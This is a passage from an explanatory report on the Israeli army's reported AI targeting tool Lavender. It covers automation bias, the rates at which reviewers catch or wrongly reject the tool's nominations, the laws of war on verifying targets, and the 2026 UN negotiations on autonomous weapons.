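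Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Horowitz and Kahn cite the opposite failure in two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system in 2003, which killed three people. The system had misidentified friendly aircraft, and the usual practice was to leave it on its automatic settings.

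The remedies for these two failures can conflict. Users who see frequent false alarms may start ignoring correct ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. But a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as it improves, even though it makes fewer of them.

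### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong, the error rate implied by the army's reported sample of Lavender's output. By the earlier formula, nominations × error rate × (1 − catch rate), reviewers with a catch rate of 10% leave 90 errors, and reviewers with a catch rate of 70% leave 30. They also reject some correct nominations, and the number lost in this way is

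nominations × (1 − error rate) × share of correct nominations rejected.

The table applies both formulas to four imaginary groups of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Correct nominations rejected | Errors left | Correct nominations lost | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nearly everything | 10% | 2% | 90 | 18 | 9.3% |
| Check well | 70% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 3.4% |
| Distrust the tool | 70% | 40% | 30 | 360 | 5.3% |
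| Reject at random | 70% | 70% | 30 | 630 | 10% |

The last group has a catch rate of 70% without reading any files, but its approved list is no more accurate than the tool's original list. A catch rate therefore means little without the number of correct nominations the reviewers rejected. Rejecting a correct nomination may leave a rocket launcher in use, while approving a wrong one may kill a civilian and his family.

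A person approves every strike in all four rows, so a rule that requires only human approval would not distinguish between them. The number of rejections can also mislead, because reviewers who reject 100 files may have found all 100 errors, or may have found 10 and discarded 90 correct nominations.

Measuring both rates requires cases with known answers. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) planted artificial targets in sonar scans and recorded which machine cues 36 trained military personnel accepted while searching for underwater threats. They defined "misuse" as the share of wrong cues accepted, or one minus the catch rate, and "disuse" as the share of correct cues rejected. They kept the tool's own error rates secret for security reasons. An army could test its target reviewers similarly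 by adding files with known answers to the queue, provided it removed them before anyone could act on them.

### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country they preferred the three non-lethal uses to the three lethal ones, and they gave the lowest score to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, that system's average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89).

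Using AI to identify potential targets for air strikes, the use closest to Lavender, drew more support than the other two lethal uses. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but that objection was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society.

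The survey measured opinions and did not test how well people catch errors. Its descriptions of the six uses gave no error rates or catch rates, so respondents could be equally comfortable with a reviewer who catches one error in ten and one who catches seven in ten.

### From simulations to wartime units

None of these experiments tested Lavender or its users. The simulations put no lives at risk, although Holbrook and colleagues showed participants images of children and of damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. Real stakes might make a reviewer more careful, but they might also make him more afraid of letting a militant go, especially in the weeks after 7 October.

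Smith and colleagues tested fatigue more realistically, keeping participants awake for about 24 hours and giving them sessions of up to three hours. Detection accuracy with the machine's cues held steady, but participants became worse at judging when they were right, and they trusted the tool less. A tired analyst might perform well enough and still give a commander a misleading idea of how certain he is. The study also tested only one day without sleep, which is much less tiring than months of war.

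The aircraft and drone tasks involved only 10 or 12 decisions each, while B. described doing dozens of checks a day. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and that the errors did not fade with further trials. Reviewers who spend weeks with one tool might learn its mistakes and take them for expertise. If so, a second officer who had used the same tool would be a weaker check than one who had not.

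Holbrook and colleagues deliberately left feedback out of the drone task to imitate decisions whose results nobody knows at the time. The omission may be realistic, since the army had reportedly dropped damage assessments for junior militants.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they left out orders from above. Participants could reject the machine's advice without answering to a commander who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require soldiers to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with an operator's bias, and they suggest testing this with teams. A cadet's ability to spot a wrong answer would be of little use in a unit whose commanders let him skip reading the intelligence behind a name.

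## Legal arguments and the rules under negotiation

The first official responses came within two weeks of the Lavender reports, when nobody outside the army could check the officers' accounts. On 5 April 2024 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas. The UN's *Noon briefing of 5 April 2024* (2024) quotes him as saying that "no part" of life-and-death decisions affecting whole families should go to "the cold calculation of algorithms". He did not name Lavender or propose a new rule. His call for independent investigations was a response to the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers and to the military procedures that let such mistakes recur.

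Taken literally, "no part" is a stricter standard than meaningful human control. It would rule out Habsora even if an analyst spent five hours on every building it suggested, because the suggestions influence which buildings anyone considers. The legal argument since then has mostly been about how people check the suggestions.

On 15 April, five UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts and not UN staff, said in a statement issued through the UN that the reports, "if proven true", would help explain the scale of death and destruction in Gaza. They called for a "reparative approach" to rebuilding, for which they held Israel and the countries that supported the war responsible, but they did not ask for a rule on AI. They noted that more than 15,000 people, almost half of the civilians killed by the time of the statement, had died in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to rely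 heavily on AI. But the looser limits on civilian deaths date from the same weeks, so the timing does not show how much of the toll was due to the software.

A more technical analysis, published by Human Rights Watch in September 2024, covered Lavender, Habsora, the tracking program Where's Daddy? and a system that used phone data to monitor evacuation across 620 blocks of Gaza. The researchers found what looked like operational data in the code of the army's evacuation website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. They concluded that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on Lavender's or Habsora's output without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. This conclusion is also conditional, because Human Rights Watch could not document when the army used the tools or what other intelligence it used alongside them.

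The analysis also explains why verification matters for a tool like Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes Lavender uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which software learns from known militants and a large unlabelled population to find people who resemble the militants. If the data contain no confirmed civilians, they cannot be used to measure directly how often the tool mistakes a civilian for a militant. Someone has to check names by hand, as the army reportedly did with its sample of several hundred.

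### What the law requires

The main rule, in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are not civilians or civilian objects. Israel has not joined the protocol, but *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

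The rule on feasible precautions sets no minimum review time. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the information available and the danger of waiting. Soldiers under fire from a building may have only moments to decide, but there is usually more time when the target is a junior militant asleep at home.

Lack of time is a weak defence of the 20-second check, because the target centre appears to have had enough staff for a much longer one. The check could still be lawful if other people did the rest of the verification, and much of the legal dispute is about whether they did.

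### The case against fast approval

In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), published the day after the Lavender reports, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that the pace and volume of target nominations can make human judgement "impossible or, de facto, meaningless". A person can verify a target only by examining the evidence, and a stressed reviewer with a long queue is more likely to defer to the machine. They quote an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

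Bo and Dorsey also rely on the duty of constant care, which requires forces to try to spare civilians throughout an operation. They argue that an army will struggle to meet this duty if it measures success by the number of targets. They add that if a tool is right 90% of the time, its users know in advance that one nomination in ten is not a lawful target.

However, a known error rate does not make a tool unlawful. Human analysts also make mistakes, and the law allows for honest mistakes made after reasonable checks. If analysts working alone were wrong 15% of the time, a tool that was wrong 10% of the time would put fewer civilians on a list of the same length. Bo and Dorsey themselves say that very fast decisions raise the same concern with or without AI.

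A commander who knows that about 10% of the men on the list are there by mistake cannot say that he had no reason to look further. If an easy check, such as asking who has been using the phone, would find some of these mistakes, the duty to do everything feasible would normally require it.

### The case for the tools

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, gives the fullest defence of the tools in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024). He argues that they are not inherently unlawful and that they can bring together intelligence an analyst would otherwise miss and replace outdated information. He thinks failing to use them could in some circumstances breach the duty to take precautions. He considers the criticism of the 20-second check too narrow because most professional armies verify a target in several steps.

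Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses the tools. He describes Lavender as a database that an analyst consults about someone already under suspicion, with no predictive function and no list of people to kill. His description follows the explanation the army had published ten days earlier, but it does not fit the lecture in which the Unit 8200 commander described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. If the officers are right, the software produced the initial suspicion as well as the information about it.

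Even then, most of Schmitt's legal reasoning would stand, because he expects an analyst to assess a machine's suggestion independently. He calls it "especially troubling" that some analysts reportedly accepted whatever the systems produced. He also says that verifying a rocket launcher can take very little time, while verifying a suspected fighter who is not currently fighting takes "far greater effort". Lavender's junior targets, who were attacked at home, are closer to the suspected fighter. If units skipped checks their orders required, Israel would still be responsible, because a state is responsible for what its soldiers do even when they exceed their authority.

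Tal Mimran, the former army legal adviser, and Gal Dahan, writing from Israel in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), call the reported check "alarming" if the account is accurate. But they describe it as a very early stage. The nomination then goes, they say, to a target room where lawyers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it. They want a separate authority to approve it as well, "without exceptions". In a later article in the journal *JUSTICE*, Mimran argues that the law measures conduct against a reasonable human commander, so there is no legal justification for a system that attacks people without human involvement.

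The target room's usefulness depends on what its members can see. If the report a lawyer receives does not mark which findings came from an algorithm, the lawyer can assess whether the strike is proportionate while assuming that the target is a militant. If he is not, the proportionality assessment is also wrong, because there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

Proportionality also raises a problem that better software would not solve. Mimran told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant, far below the limits reported for junior militants in the Gaza war. Bo and Dorsey argue that a blanket allowance of this kind fails to weigh each attack. The army denies using one. Schmitt notes that neither Lavender nor Habsora estimates civilian harm, so this part of the argument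 is about human policy.

These lawyers' conclusions differ more than their views of the law. None of them defends accepting a tool's nominations wholesale. Schmitt and Mimran accept more of the army's account of the later steps, while Bo and Dorsey rely on the testimony.

### Precautions before anyone reviews a name

Wolf thinks the debate has concentrated too much on the human operator. He uses the reported accounts of Lavender and Where's Daddy? as an illustration, without assuming that they are accurate, and looks for precautions at each stage of targeting:

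1. Decide which class of people the army may lawfully attack.
2. Choose a method for sorting people into that class, such as a soldier's judgement or software.
3. Choose the features that the method will use.
4. Classify each person.
5. Identify and locate the person before the attack.

B.'s 20-second review took place at the fourth stage. If the army's definition of a militant was broad enough to include police officers, as B. said it sometimes was, the mistake was made at the first stage, and a careful reviewer applying that definition would repeat it. Frequent changes of phone or address become a factor at the third stage. At the fifth stage, a phone may be in the house while its owner is somewhere else.

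Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so a commander cannot leave all verification to the last person in the chain. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are misidentified men, checking only the target's sex would catch none of them. Better features that halved the errors would leave 50, even with the same poor check. But they would not show which 50 men were misidentified, and Wolf concludes that human oversight remains essential.

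The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also links the risks of decision support to how people use it. Human Rights Watch cites its warnings that users may rely too much on such systems and that a faster pace may prevent them from examining the sources. The ICRC generally holds that forces must be able to use any new technology within existing law, and must do so. Mimran and Dahan cite its view that preserving human control and judgement is essential. The ICRC's concern about speed is close to Bo and Dorsey's, but its position does not imply that decision-support systems are unlawful in themselves.

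### Why Lavender falls outside the weapons talks

The UN talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that adds a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been working on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

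Lavender does not meet this definition for two reasons. It has no weapon attached, since other people and systems locate the target and carry out the strike. A person also approves each name. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, agrees that none of the four tools is such a weapon.

One could argue that an officer who checks only for a male voice has not approved the target, so the machine has in effect chosen it. This is a reasonable moral description of the case, but it does not make the machine a weapon. Accepting the argument would also require negotiators to define how much thought counts as a decision.

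The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would apply to software like Lavender if it launched strikes itself, but not if a person spent 20 seconds approving each name, even though the same men might be killed in both cases.

### Three ways to close the gap

| Option | What it would require in the 20-second case |
|---|---|
| Widen the definition of an autonomous weapon | Treat an empty approval as no approval, so that the limits or bans on autonomous weapons apply |
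| Write separate rules for decision support | Have the reviewer consult evidence that the tool did not produce, and have a second authority approve the target |
| Enforce existing law | Have the army show, with tests and records, that its reviewers did everything feasible to verify the target |

Widening the definition would have the most drastic effect. Bo and Dorsey advise against it because they fear that adding decision support to the Geneva group's work would endanger its progress on autonomous weapons. Another objection is practical. If the rule depended on whether an approval was real, an army could lengthen the check without giving reviewers any more information.

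A minimum review time has the same weakness, because an analyst can leave a file open for the required time without reading it. The rule would also delay strikes on launchers that soldiers can verify at once. The workload would be manageable, since ten minutes for each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or eight days for 100 people working eight hours a day.

Separate rules could specify the evidence required for approval and let the review time vary. Mimran and Dahan's second approval would also need an evidence requirement, or two people could approve the same score in 40 seconds. The rules would also need to define which software they cover, which is difficult because the software is dual-use. Bo and Dorsey give the example of facial recognition, which unlocks phones and also helps armies find people to attack. Schmitt notes that an army could use Lavender itself to decide whom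 to detain or question.

Existing law needs no new definition, but lawyers disagree about whether one of its main tools, legal review, covers systems such as Lavender. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. (The campaign group Article 36 is named after it.) Mimran and Dahan consider Lavender a new means of warfare and want Israel to review it, though they acknowledge that Israel has not joined the protocol and that the article's status as customary law is disputed. Bo and Dorsey think decision-support systems do not fit squarely into these categories, but they also favour legal reviews.

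A single review before deployment might have missed the problem because, according to the officers, the army dropped the fuller check only after it began using the lists. A useful review would have to recur whenever an army lowers a threshold or removes a check. It would also need to test the people as well as the software, for instance by measuring what share of errors they catch in files with known answers.

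Training could make officers more alert to automation bias, and Mimran and Dahan want it to cover technical, ethical and legal questions. But it would make little difference if a commander had told an officer he need not look at the intelligence. Records would be more useful in that case, because they could show who had given that permission. The army already holds many of the relevant records, but no outside body can make it release them. This is the main weakness of relying on existing law, and a separate treaty would share it unless states agreed to inspections or disclosure.

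### The Geneva decision

According to a UN transcript, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Midway through the existing treaty's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

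The conference ended on 20 November without agreeing to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the final document that the UN posted as adopted. Under that document, the experts must write an instrument without prejudging its legal nature, meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Their report will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Their previous mandate, from 2023, covered only the elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself.

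*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) sums up the outcome in its title. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a draft protocol within a year. The conference works by consensus, so any one government can block a result. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

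The decision does not extend the talks to decision support. The conference endorsed the elements in the experts' September report. According to 日本時事新聞, those elements exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides the specific target and the timing. On paper, this excludes the army's four-step procedure.

Some of the elements would nevertheless suit Lavender well. They include measures against automation bias and biased data, limits on target types and on the duration and area of an operation, and a responsible human command, and they state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The Geneva text is not written for decision-support systems, but a government could voluntarily apply all of these elements to its own.

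In August, ICRC (2026) set out the elements it wanted in a binding instrument, and during the conference ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. After the conference, the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. Both proposals concern autonomous weapons, so neither would require analysts to spend longer reviewing a name from Lavender. The experts next meet on 1 March 2027.

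### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so no single government can block them. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the Geneva parties to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not widen the subject of the Geneva talks.

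*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that recent UN discussions have added a forum on the governance of military uses of AI. This forum is separate from the Geneva group's weapons talks, and its subject is broad enough to include software that nominates targets, which makes it a more natural place for rules on Lavender. It is much less advanced than the Geneva talks, which already have agreed elements and a deadline.

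Bo and Dorsey proposed in April 2024 that the First Committee take up decision support. The new forum partly matches that proposal, but the Lavender reports may not have led to it, since UN bodies were already discussing the issue before the war. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution that stressed the importance of human decisions in the use of force and warned against relying on unrepresentative data.
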